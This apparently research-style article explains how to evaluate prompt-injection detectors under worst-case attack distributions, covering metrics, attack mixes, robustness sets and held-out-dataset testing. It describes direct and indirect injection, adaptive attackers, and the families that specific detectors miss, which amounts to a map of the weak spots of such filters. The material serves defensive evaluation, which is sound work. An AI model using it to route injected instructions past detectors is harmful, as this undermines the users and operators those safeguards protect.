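# Worst-Case Evaluation of Prompt-Injection Detectors

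## What a detector's score measures and why the test mix matters

Prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. It works because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request, and any email or web page the task involves as one stream. Position in that stream does not reliably separate instructions from data. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, defines the problem more broadly as prompts that alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. It adds that the text need not be visible to humans.

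A common defence is a detector, a classifier that scores an input and flags it as an attack when the score is high enough. Developers choose among detectors by their results on benchmarks, which are prepared sets of attacks and harmless texts. Each result is an average over attacks that somebody picked, and a real attacker has no reason to send them in the same proportions. Worst-case evaluation is therefore a search for the lowest performance over a stated range of attack distributions.

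### Where a detector sits

The attacks in a test set depend on how its creators define prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text, usually to break rules in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). In an indirect injection, the text is in outside material such as a document, an email or the output of a software tool. *AlignSentinel* (2026) builds a benchmark that covers both. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on indirect injection and treats ordinary chatbot conversation as free of injections because users are unlikely to attack themselves. It also separates injections from jailbreaks, which try to get harmful output past a model's safety training.

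Indirect injection matters most for agents, which are language models that call tools on a user's behalf to search a mailbox, look up a calendar or read a file. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The agent calls a tool, the detector scores the output before it reaches the model, and the application either drops a flagged output or stops the task and asks a human. If the detector passes a calendar entry that contains an attacker's instructions, the agent may act on them. If it flags harmless text, the user loses the task. In one of Liu's banking examples, the tool returns only a confirmation of a new password, and PIGuard, an openly released detector, scores that message 1.00.

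*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies a simpler gateway, where the detector receives one string and either blocks or forwards it, with no record of earlier requests. An attack counts as successful if the detector forwards it. The result therefore measures only the filter, not whether the model behind it would have followed the injected instructions.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors output a score between 0 and 1 and flag an input when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate (true-positive rate, or recall) is the fraction of attacks that the detector flags; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate (false-positive rate) is the fraction of harmless inputs that it flags. The threshold determines both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Jacob and colleagues tested the first version of Prompt Guard, a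 detector from Meta, at several thresholds. At the default of 0.5, it flagged 22.8% of attacks and 2.9% of harmless inputs. At 0.99988, it flagged 12.8% of attacks and 1.0% of harmless inputs. Meta had measured a 71% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate on different test data.

F1, the summary figure in many detector papers, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that are attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injections in web pages, uses these standard definitions. Precision, and therefore F1, depends on the share of harmless inputs in the test set. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs has an F1 of 0.94 if half the test inputs are attacks, and 0.62 if one in a hundred is.

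The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly drawn attack scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless input; 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. AUC gives thresholds that nobody would deploy the same weight as useful ones. In Jacob and colleagues' comparison, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.874 and InjecGuard, another open detector, had 0.765. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, InjecGuard detected more attacks than Prompt Guard, catching 20.4% of them.

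### Kinds of detector

Fine-tuned text classifiers are the detectors that teams most often download and use unmodified. Developers make them by further training a small pretrained language model on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first Prompt Guard, which Meta fine-tuned from a model with 86 million parameters. Its successor, Prompt Guard 2, comes in two sizes, labelled 86M and 22M. Prompt Guard 2 is one layer of *LlamaFirewall* (2025), a guardrail system that also inspects the agent's reasoning for signs that untrusted text has influenced it. ProtectAI v2 and Deepset v2 are classifiers of the same type from other developers.

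A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge. It receives the text and a question, such as whether the text tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. This takes no training, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested four versions of the prompt on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Detection of indirect injections ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false alarms, to 93%, with 18.9% false alarms. Each prompt gives a single operating point, with no threshold to adjust. Liu instead uses the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" relative to "No" as its first token, which gives a score with an adjustable threshold, like any other detector's.

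Linear probes detect attacks from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes the text. Fomin records the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at its final layer, at the end of the user's message, and fits a logistic regression that turns them into a probability of attack. The fitting takes minutes, but a developer who reaches a model only through a closed commercial interface cannot read its activations, and would have to run a second, open model beside it to use a probe.

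### One detector, three test mixes

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a technique, a delivery route or a source dataset. The test mix is each family's share of the attacks in a test set. Suppose a hypothetical detector, at one fixed threshold, catches 95% of attacks that users type, 80% of attacks in emails and 40% of attacks in tool outputs. Three evaluators each test it on a different mix.

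| Typed / email / tool output | Contribution of each family, in points | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 76 + 12 + 2 | 90% |
| equal shares | 31.7 + 26.7 + 13.3 | 71.7% |
| 10% / 20% / 70% | 9.5 + 16 + 28 | 53.5% |

The detector has not changed from one row to the next. The whole spread of 36.5 points comes from the choice of attacks.

In general, if $d_i$ is the detection rate on family $i$ and $w_i$ is that family's share of the attacks, with the shares adding up to 1, then

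$$D(w) = \sum_i w_i d_i .$$

Typical performance is $D(w)$ at the mix that a deployed detector can expect to meet. If the operator in the example expects 80/15/5, typical performance is 90%. For the worst case, the evaluator first declares a plausible set $W$, the attack distributions that could occur, and then takes the lowest value over it:

$$D_{\text{worst}} = \min_{w \in W} D(w).$$

If every mix is allowed, the worst-case detection rate in the example is 40%, the rate on the weakest family, because a weighted average cannot fall below the smallest value being averaged. If the evaluator has grounds to believe that tool outputs never carry more than half of the attacks, the worst-case rate rises to 60%, which occurs when half the attacks are in tool outputs and the other half are all in emails.

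The formula holds only if every $d_i$ is measured at the same threshold and stays fixed when the shares change. The second condition may fail, because a family's rate is itself an average over the attacks in that family. For example, Fomin's probe is right on 98.9% of one dataset of indirect injections and 63.1% of another, so a single rate for "indirect injection" depends on the mix of datasets behind it. AUC follows the same formula, with each family's AUC in place of $d_i$, provided the harmless inputs stay the same. F1 also changes with the mix, but not linearly.

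Real detectors are at least as uneven as the invented one. Fomin's figures for each attack type are below, with each detector at its own operating point. "Extraction" means attempts to obtain hidden information such as a password.

| Detector | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100.0% | 4.2% |
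| Deepset v2 | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| Llama as judge | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% | 4.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.2% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 6.8% |

ProtectAI v2 would detect 90.8% of attacks in a test set with nine extraction attempts for every indirect injection, but only 17.2% if the proportions were reversed. Deepset v2's detection rate hardly changes with the mix, but it flags four in five harmless inputs. A detector that flagged every input would have a worst-case detection rate of 100%, so a worst-case figure needs a stated threshold.

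The mix in a published benchmark often reflects which labelled data its builders could find. PIDS-Bench sorts its 18,363 attacks into six strategies, with shares of 29%, 24%, 15%, 13%, 10% and 9%. One public dataset supplied 8,423 of those attacks, and Shire and Kim added generated paraphrases to the two strategies that had few examples. The shares barely affect the overall scores of the two neural classifiers they fine-tuned, because both catch about 96% or more of every strategy. The subject of the attack can matter much more. On a separate set with equal numbers of medical, legal, financial and programming attacks, one of the two classifiers catches at least 99% in each of the first three subjects and 43.5% in programming, averaged over five training runs that varied widely. Its overall rate on that set is 85.7%, much higher than the operator of a coding assistant could expect. A detector's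 score can therefore seem not to depend on the mix only because the evaluator sorted the attacks by the wrong property.

The mix can also determine which of two detectors scores higher. On BIPIA, a benchmark with attacks in emails, tables and code answers, Liu finds that PIGuard catches 95.1% and the larger Prompt Guard 2 catches 10.4%. On AgentDojo, which simulates an agent's office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, the figures are 2.1% and 69.4%. By the formula, PIGuard catches more attacks overall when BIPIA's attacks make up more than about 44% of the mix, and Prompt Guard 2 catches more when their share is lower. The 44% figure is only a rough guide, because Liu set the threshold separately on each benchmark to hold false alarms at 1%, and a deployed detector with a single threshold would have somewhat different rates.

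### Fixed collections, shifted distributions and adaptive attackers

Most published detection rates come from a fixed collection of attacks, gathered before the test and not altered in response to the detector. Shire and Kim explicitly assume an attacker who draws from a fixed distribution over the six strategies, gets no feedback from the detector and never revises an attack. Each attack family's share of the test and its detection rate are therefore fixed in advance, and the result describes that collection.

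A shifted-distribution test keeps the detector and threshold the same but changes the attacks. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran such a test on ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each threshold so that about 1% of harmless standalone prompts would raise an alarm, then kept it fixed while testing other kinds of attack, including instructions inside emails and tables. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the attack set. A shift may change only the shares $w_i$, or it may add attack families that the evaluator has never measured, whose $d_i$ is therefore unknown. Neither kind of shift involves attackers adapting to the detector, and Fomin warns that a classifier that handles such a shift well may still fail against attacks designed to evade it.

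An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the detector's design or its answers. This lowers the detection rate within each family, because the attacker can search the family for attacks that the detector misses. Liu therefore treats detection rates on benchmark attacks as upper bounds. A result against an adaptive attacker can be interpreted only alongside the attack budget, which is the number of tries, the computation and the knowledge that the test allowed. The 2025 attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, as summarized by the OECD, uses similar categories: the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge.

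The number of tries alone can greatly change the measured attack success rate. *BrowseSafe++* counts an adaptive attack as successful if at least one attempt reaches its goal, and reports success on the first attempt separately. If a detector stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker with ten tries has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once.

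## Deciding which attack distributions are plausible

A worst-case detection rate can be interpreted only once the evaluator has stated which attack distributions count as plausible. If the set contains every possible distribution over attack texts, it includes one that consists of a single missed attack sent over and over, so the worst-case rate is zero for any detector that misses anything. Real detectors do miss attacks. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues, who in 2025 used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and injections. If the set contains only last year's recorded attacks, in last year's proportions, there is only one distribution, and the worst-case rate is last year's average. Adding distributions to the set can only lower the worst-case rate or leave it unchanged.

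Take the hypothetical detector again, with detection rates of 95%, 80% and 40% on typed attacks, emails and tool outputs, and an expected mix of 80/15/5. At one fixed threshold, its worst-case rate runs from 90% down to zero, depending on the set:

| Plausible set | Worst mix (typed / email / tool output) | Worst-case detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| The expected mix only | 80 / 15 / 5 | 90% |
| Each family's expected weight may double or halve | 50 / 37.5 / 12.5 | 82.5% |
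| Any fifth of the expected attacks, selected by family | 0 / 75 / 25 | 70% |
| Any mix with no share above 50% | 0 / 50 / 50 | 60% |
| Any mix of the three families | 0 / 0 / 100 | 40% |
| Any attack text | one missed text, repeated | 0% |

### A finite list of families

The simplest plausible set is a list of attack distributions, one for each family:

$$W = \{P_1, \dots, P_k\}, \qquad D_{\text{worst}} = \min_i d_i .$$

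Many published tests that use more than one collection have this form. Biswas uses each public dataset to represent one kind of shift, and Shire and Kim test their detectors on a short series of named shifts under one frozen protocol. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists three test conditions, each pairing a source of attacks with a source of harmless texts. In one, the harmless texts deliberately contain attack-like wording. A detector's score can therefore fall from one condition to the next because of the attacks, the harmless texts or both.

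*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for each attack family, using detectors that read signals from inside the protected model. The detectors' thresholds were set to flag 1% or 5% of a sample of harmless prompts. Across twelve jailbreak families and four language models, a detector sometimes had a high AUC but still caught few attacks from a particular family.

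The minimum over a list of families depends on how the evaluator groups attacks into families, and public data give little help with that. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, comes with a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. A source label may refer to a dataset, an aggregate of several collections or an attack method, so a minimum over the 48 labels would compare unlike things. A family can also be much narrower than its name suggests. In one of the twelve released families that Tehabsim and colleagues used, every prompt carries the same underlying request. They built a replacement with 850 different requests to test whether the detectors behaved the same way when the request varied.

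Splitting a family either lowers the minimum or leaves it unchanged. If the 40% on tool outputs is the average of two equal halves, one at 70% and the other at 10%, then listing the halves separately lowers the worst case from 40% to 10%, even though the detector hasn't changed. If every text is its own family, the minimum is zero again.

### All mixtures of the families

Attackers do not take turns by family, so a more natural set contains every mixture:

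$$W = \Big\{ \sum_i w_i P_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1 \Big\}.$$

This set is infinite, but its minimum always falls on a single family, as it did in the three-family example. With $d_{\min}$ as the lowest of the family rates,

$$D(w) = \sum_i w_i d_i \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i d_{\min} = d_{\min},$$

and the two sides are equal when all the weight is on the weakest family (if two families tie for last place, any blend of the two does equally badly). The argument needs only that the score is linear in the shares. It carries over to F1 as long as the proportion of harmless inputs and the false-alarm rate stay fixed, because F1 then rises and falls with the detection rate.

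*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter for harmful prompts that, at its default threshold, caught all 60 attacks from one unfamiliar family, all 100 from another and none of the 60 from a third. Its detection rate is 73% if the attacks are pooled, 67% if the families are weighted equally, and zero under the worst mixture, which contains only the third family. At a much lower threshold the filter caught every attack in all three families, so the zero reflects the default threshold as much as the filter. The samples are also small.

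Mixtures of attack families therefore add nothing to the list for a single fixed detector. They become useful when the evaluator compares several detectors, because the least favourable mix, on which even the best available detector does badly, can combine several families.

### Capping each family's share

An evaluator may think it absurd that every attack would come through tool outputs. A cap $c$ on each share rules that out:

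$$W_c = \Big\{ w \;:\; 0 \le w_i \le c,\ \sum_i w_i = 1 \Big\}, \qquad c \ge \tfrac{1}{k}.$$

The minimum can be found without optimization software, because moving weight to a family with a lower detection rate always reduces the total. The worst mix therefore fills the family with the lowest detection rate up to its cap, then the next lowest, until the shares add up to 1. In the three-family example, a cap of 50% gives (40 + 80)/2 = 60%, as before. With a cap of 40%, typed attacks make up the remaining 20% of the mix, and the total is 16 + 32 + 19 = 67%. The *Reflex-Guard* filter, which scores zero without a cap, would score 50% with a cap of 50%.

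In finance, this calculation is called conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For a detector, the loss is a miss. If a reference test set has equal shares of $k$ families, capping each share at $c$ is the same as averaging over the worst fraction $\alpha = 1/(kc)$ of that test set. With three families and a cap of 50%, $\alpha$ is two thirds, and the worst two thirds of the test set are the tool outputs and the emails. If the reference mix has unequal shares $p_i$, the matching caps are $p_i/\alpha$.

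Caps tied to a reference mix are less sensitive than a flat cap to how the families are drawn. If we again split the tool outputs into halves with rates of 70% and 10%, the worst mix under a flat 50% cap puts half of its weight on each half, and the worst-case rate falls from 60% to 40%. With a cap tied to the equal-share test set, the worst two thirds of that set still consist of all the tool outputs and emails, so the worst-case rate stays at 60%.

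Whether a cap on any one family's share of attacks is justified depends on who is attacking. A service attacked by many unrelated people will probably never see a single family make up all of its attacks in a month. But a determined attacker who knows which family the detector misses most often has no reason to send anything else, so the uncapped figure applies. The statistical methods that follow come mostly from medicine, where nobody selects patients to fool the model.

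### Subpopulations of a reference distribution

Caps on named families miss weaknesses that cut across them. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, evaluate a finished model over every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of a reference distribution $P$:

$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha = \{ Q \;:\; P = aQ + (1-a)Q' \text{ for some } a \ge \alpha \text{ and some distribution } Q' \}.$$

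If $Q$ is a fifth of $P$, nothing can be more than five times as common in $Q$ as in $P$. For the operator who expects 80% typed attacks, 15% emails and 5% tool outputs, this limits emails to 75% of $Q$ and tool outputs to 25%, but doesn't effectively limit typed attacks. The worst fifth consists entirely of emails and tool outputs, both at their limits. The detector catches 80% of the emails and 40% of the tool outputs, so its detection rate on this fifth is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70%.

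The evaluator has to choose the attributes $Z$ by which a subpopulation can differ from the whole. Let $\mu(Z)$ be the average loss among cases with attributes $Z$, which for a detector is their miss rate. Li and colleagues use a known result to turn the search over infinitely many subpopulations into a search for one number, $\eta$:

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \mathbb{E}_Q[\mu(Z)] = \inf_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(Z) - \eta)_+\big] \Big\},$$

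where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is conditional value at risk. In the example, $\eta$ = 20% attains the minimum. Only tool outputs have a higher miss rate, by 40 points, and they are 5% of the expected attacks, so the expression equals 20 + (0.05 × 40)/0.2 = 30% misses, or 70% detected.

Finer attributes give lower worst-case detection rates. If $Z$ identifies each individual text, the worst fifth of the expected attacks contains all the misses. The detector misses 10% of the expected attacks overall, so it catches only half of that fifth. At $\alpha$ = 10%, the worst tenth consists entirely of misses and the detection rate is zero. Useful attributes for an injection detector, such as the language, length, subject and delivery route of a text, probably lie between these extremes.

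Li and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ by the smallest group the model must serve. In data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, they set it to 5%, based on the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. At that size, the prediction loss was up to six times the average for all four models they compared. They also suggest that an evaluator who wants to avoid choosing $\alpha$ can state the worst acceptable loss and report the smallest subpopulation size at which the model still meets it. If the operator in the example requires a 75% detection rate, that size is 25%. Every subpopulation defined by attack family that makes up at least a quarter of the expected attacks meets the requirement, but some smaller ones do not.

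Some evidence suggests that worst-subpopulation figures predict how well a model will perform when its inputs change. Li and colleagues compared four classifiers of satellite images that had nearly equal accuracy, 59% to 61%, on images from before 2014. One model had the best average loss, but another, built on the image-and-text model CLIP, did best on the worst-subpopulation figures. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. On the African images, the hardest region, it scored 38% and the others 31% to 33%. This is only one dataset, however, and no adversary caused the change over time.

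Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, add a restriction that matters in practice. The evaluator names some variables whose distribution must stay fixed and others that may vary, and the method finds the worst subsample of a given size that respects this division. They tested a model for diagnosing sepsis at one hospital and asked what would happen if doctors ordered a laboratory test differently for the same kinds of patients. Holding demographics and disease status fixed, they computed the accuracy on worst subsamples of every size. A second hospital had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, against 11% at the first. The worst subsample with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the patients, and the model's accuracy on it roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. (Li and colleagues dispute the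 statistical correction in Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator, an objection that concerns estimation error and leaves the definition of the set intact.)

An evaluator of detectors could use the same division, for instance by fixing the delivery routes, which the application determines, and letting the techniques vary within each route. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that reweighting only changes how often events occur in the data, so it cannot add events that never occurred. This applies at least as much to attacks. Data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will do in intensive care. Likewise, a collection of email injections cannot show how a detector will do on injections in tool outputs, however small a subpopulation the evaluator considers.

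### Impossible worlds and parametric shifts

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that the worst subpopulation of a modest size can describe a world that could not exist. In their simulated clinic, half of the patients are sick. Doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, and a model predicts disease partly from whether the test was ordered. If the proportion of sick patients is kept fixed, the worst 20% can consist entirely of healthy patients who had the test and sick patients who did not, which describes a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The same happens at any size below 27%, because 27% of the healthy patients had the test and 27% of the sick patients did not.

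The worst fifth in the detector example has a similar flaw. It contains no typed attacks, but an operator with a public chat box should expect some.

Their remedy is to describe the permitted changes explicitly, with a parameter $\delta$ that moves the reference distribution and a bounded set $\Delta$ of allowed values:

$$\sup_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{E}_{P_\delta}[\text{loss}].$$

In the clinic example, one parameter changes how often everybody is tested, and another changes it only for sick patients. The evaluator finds the worst shift, asks people who know the field whether it is realistic, tightens the limits if they say it isn't, and repeats. Thams and colleagues did three rounds with a model that started at 75% accuracy. With no limits, the worst case was the absurd hospital, where accuracy fell to 16%. Limiting how far testing of the sick could differ from testing of the healthy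 raised worst-case accuracy to 50%, but the worst case was then a hospital that tested nobody. In the last round, testing could only rise or fall for everyone together, and could fall by at most 20 percentage points. Worst-case accuracy was then 69%.

For attack families with expected shares $p_i$, a shift of this type is

$$w_i(\delta) = \frac{p_i e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j}}, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \lambda .$$

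Setting $\lambda = \ln 2$ lets each family's weight double or halve before rescaling. In the example, the worst choice halves the typed attacks and doubles the other two, which turns 80/15/5 into 40/30/10 and, after rescaling, 50/37.5/12.5. The detection rate for this mix is 82.5%. No family disappears, and an operator can read the resulting mix and challenge it.

The limit $\lambda$ still needs a justification. In a second experiment, on a classifier of face images, Thams and colleagues varied the size of the permitted shift. Average accuracy under the worst shifts their method found was 87.4% at the smallest size they tried and 64.8% at the largest, compared with 91.2% without any shift. They also warn that leaving an important real change out of the set produces an overly optimistic figure and false confidence. Each round of tightening through expert review can only raise the score or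 leave it unchanged, so developers who review their own detector could keep calling mixes unrealistic until the score looks good. Publishing every excluded mix with the reason for excluding it would at least let readers check those decisions.

### Conditions for a valid attack

So far we have considered only the proportions of different attacks in the plausible set. The choice of which texts to include also matters, and it matters more for the worst-case detection rate than for the average. Suppose 5% of the attacks in a test set are mislabelled and the detector correctly passes all of them. The average detection rate falls by at most five points, but if those texts form their own family, the worst-case rate is zero. There is no established standard for including a text, but four conditions seem reasonable.

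The text should still work as an attack on the protected model. A detector does the user no harm by passing a text that the model would ignore. If half of the texts in a family no longer work, and a detector flags only the ones that do, its measured rate is 50% when it should be 100%. Checking whether a text still works is hard. Tehabsim and colleagues audited labels from two jailbreak benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, by hand and found that the labels did not reliably indicate actionable harm. They therefore interpret their detection rates as the share of attack prompts flagged, not as a measure of harmful outputs prevented.

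The attack text should fit the route by which it reaches the application. *CourtGuard* (2025), which describes a detector made of several language-model agents, takes its attacks from LLMail-Inject, a collection of over 460,000 attacks submitted to an email-based challenge. These attacks are natural candidates for an email assistant's plausible set, but poor ones for a tool that returns only a number or a fixed confirmation, unless the attacker can alter the tool itself. The format also matters. The *CourtGuard* test merged each email's subject and body into one prompt, so an application that scores the two fields separately would give its detector different inputs.

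The attack should be within the attacker's means, stated as an attack budget. Anyone can download an openly released detector such as Prompt Guard 2 and query it privately as often as they like, so the set of plausible distributions for it should include attacks by people who have done so. For a closed detector that locks an account after a few flagged messages, the same attacks may require more tries than an outsider gets. The definition of the set should separate attacks by people who adapt to the detector from mere shifts in the data, so that readers can see which produced the minimum score.

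Finally, the label on each attack text should be beyond dispute. *LlamaFirewall* describes a Meta test set that counts only jailbreak techniques as attacks, whether or not the content is harmful. Fomin's benchmark also counts plain requests for restricted content as malicious. A detector built to Meta's definition could therefore have its lowest detection rate on plain harmful requests, which it was never meant to flag. An evaluator can leave these requests out, or report the minimum detection rate with and without them.

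## Testing on attack data from unseen sources

An evaluator can declare attacks from unfamiliar sources plausible, but cannot test a detector on data that nobody has collected. Leave-one-dataset-out testing imitates the situation with the data at hand, by treating each source dataset in turn as the unfamiliar one. It has four steps:

1. Collect $K$ labelled datasets from different sources, and merge any that share a design.
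2. Set one dataset, $D_i$, aside and train the classifier on the other $K-1$.
3. Run that classifier, $f_{-i}$, on $D_i$ and record its detection rate, accuracy or some other metric.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, which takes $K$ separate classifiers.

This gives one score per source, $\text{Metric}(f_{-i}, D_i)$. The evaluator can list the $K$ scores, average them, or pool all the predictions and compute a single figure such as AUC.

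### Why random splits flatter a detector

Evaluators usually pool all the texts and split them at random into training and test sets. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, the evaluator trains the classifier on four fifths of the texts, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every text has been in the test set once. The classifier is always tested on texts it hasn't seen, but it has trained on other texts from the same datasets.

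Texts from the same dataset tend to look alike, which can reveal their label. In Fomin's benchmark, every prompt from Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, is an attack and carries the same system prompt. After a random split, about four fifths of these prompts are in the training data. A classifier could then label the rest correctly by recognizing the system prompt, without learning anything about attacks. A smaller dataset, Gandalf, uses the same system prompt, so Fomin merged the two to prevent a classifier trained on one from recognizing the other. Of the 17 datasets that remained after the merger, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so the source determines the label for 11 of them.

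### Fomin's comparison

Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. They cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections and extraction attempts, as well as harmless material such as office emails and ordinary questions. The main detector is a linear probe on a language model's activations, which Fomin built on four models. The table gives its AUC under each procedure.

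| Base model | Cross-validation | Held-out datasets | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two printed AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the gap Fomin reports. On unfamiliar datasets, the Qwen probes lose about twice as much performance as the other two. A developer who saw only the cross-validated figures would think all four probes were equally good.

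Separate test sets don't help if they come from the same sources. Six of the datasets have official test splits, on which the Llama probe's AUC was 0.997. Fomin compared its accuracy on those splits with its accuracy when the whole dataset was missing from training:

| Dataset | Official test split | Whole dataset held out | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
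| Mosscap (attacks only) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron emails (harmless only) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and the deepset split has only 116 texts, so small differences mean little. Sampling cannot explain the large gaps, which appear in both missed attacks and false alarms. On Enron, the probe raised false alarms on 17.4% of the emails when it had not trained on that dataset.

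The pooled AUC of 0.912 calls for some caution because each dataset's scores come from a different classifier. Pooling compares an attack scored by one classifier with a harmless text scored by another, even if the two classifiers' scores are not comparable. AUCs for single datasets avoid this problem, but they can be computed only for datasets that contain both attacks and harmless texts. They range from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on safeguard, a variation that the pooled figure does not show.

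The results on individual datasets also depend heavily on the base model and on where its activations are read. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 injections in tool responses. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of them without having trained on any, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, detection was 28.7% with activations from a middle layer and 64.8% with activations from the last. On Llama-3.1-8B, reading the activations a few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, cut detection of the LLMail-Inject emails from 71.4% to 29.1%. A developer could not have foreseen these differences from cross-validation, where all four models in the main comparison scored above 0.99.

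### Dataset shortcuts

Fomin trained a second classifier to identify, from the activations, which of 18 datasets a text came from. It was right 89.1% of the time on the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96.6% on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text.

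Fomin then looked for features whose usefulness depends on a particular dataset. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means that removing any single dataset barely changes the feature's weight. A retention near zero means that the feature loses most of its weight when one dataset is removed, and a negative retention means that its weight changes sign. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is a choice, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share of shortcuts on Llama from 14% to 56%.

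When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of shortcuts in *False Sense of Security*, although their probes detect harmful requests, not injections. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on a random split, but they recognized only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. A simple classifier that only counts short word sequences did nearly as well on the random split, so a high score there does not require understanding meaning.

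Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the harmful content of the requests with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still flagged most of these requests, correctly passing only 8% to 37%. When the researchers had the innocent versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests rephrased, the probes passed 83% to 100% of them. The probes had evidently relied largely on the wording of the requests. Training on only two datasets is a severe test, however. Fomin's probe, trained on 16, caught 90.8% of AdvBench when that dataset was held out, but only 42.8% of HarmBench.

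### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B. The changes below are in the overall score on held-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting texts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
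| Weighting by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless texts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the remedies comes close to closing the gap. The second is the most informative because it lowered the score, whereas removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points on average. The remedy raised accuracy on LLMail-Inject by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Fomin infers that the directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing the former also removes some of the latter. Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings, so another version of one of these methods might do better.

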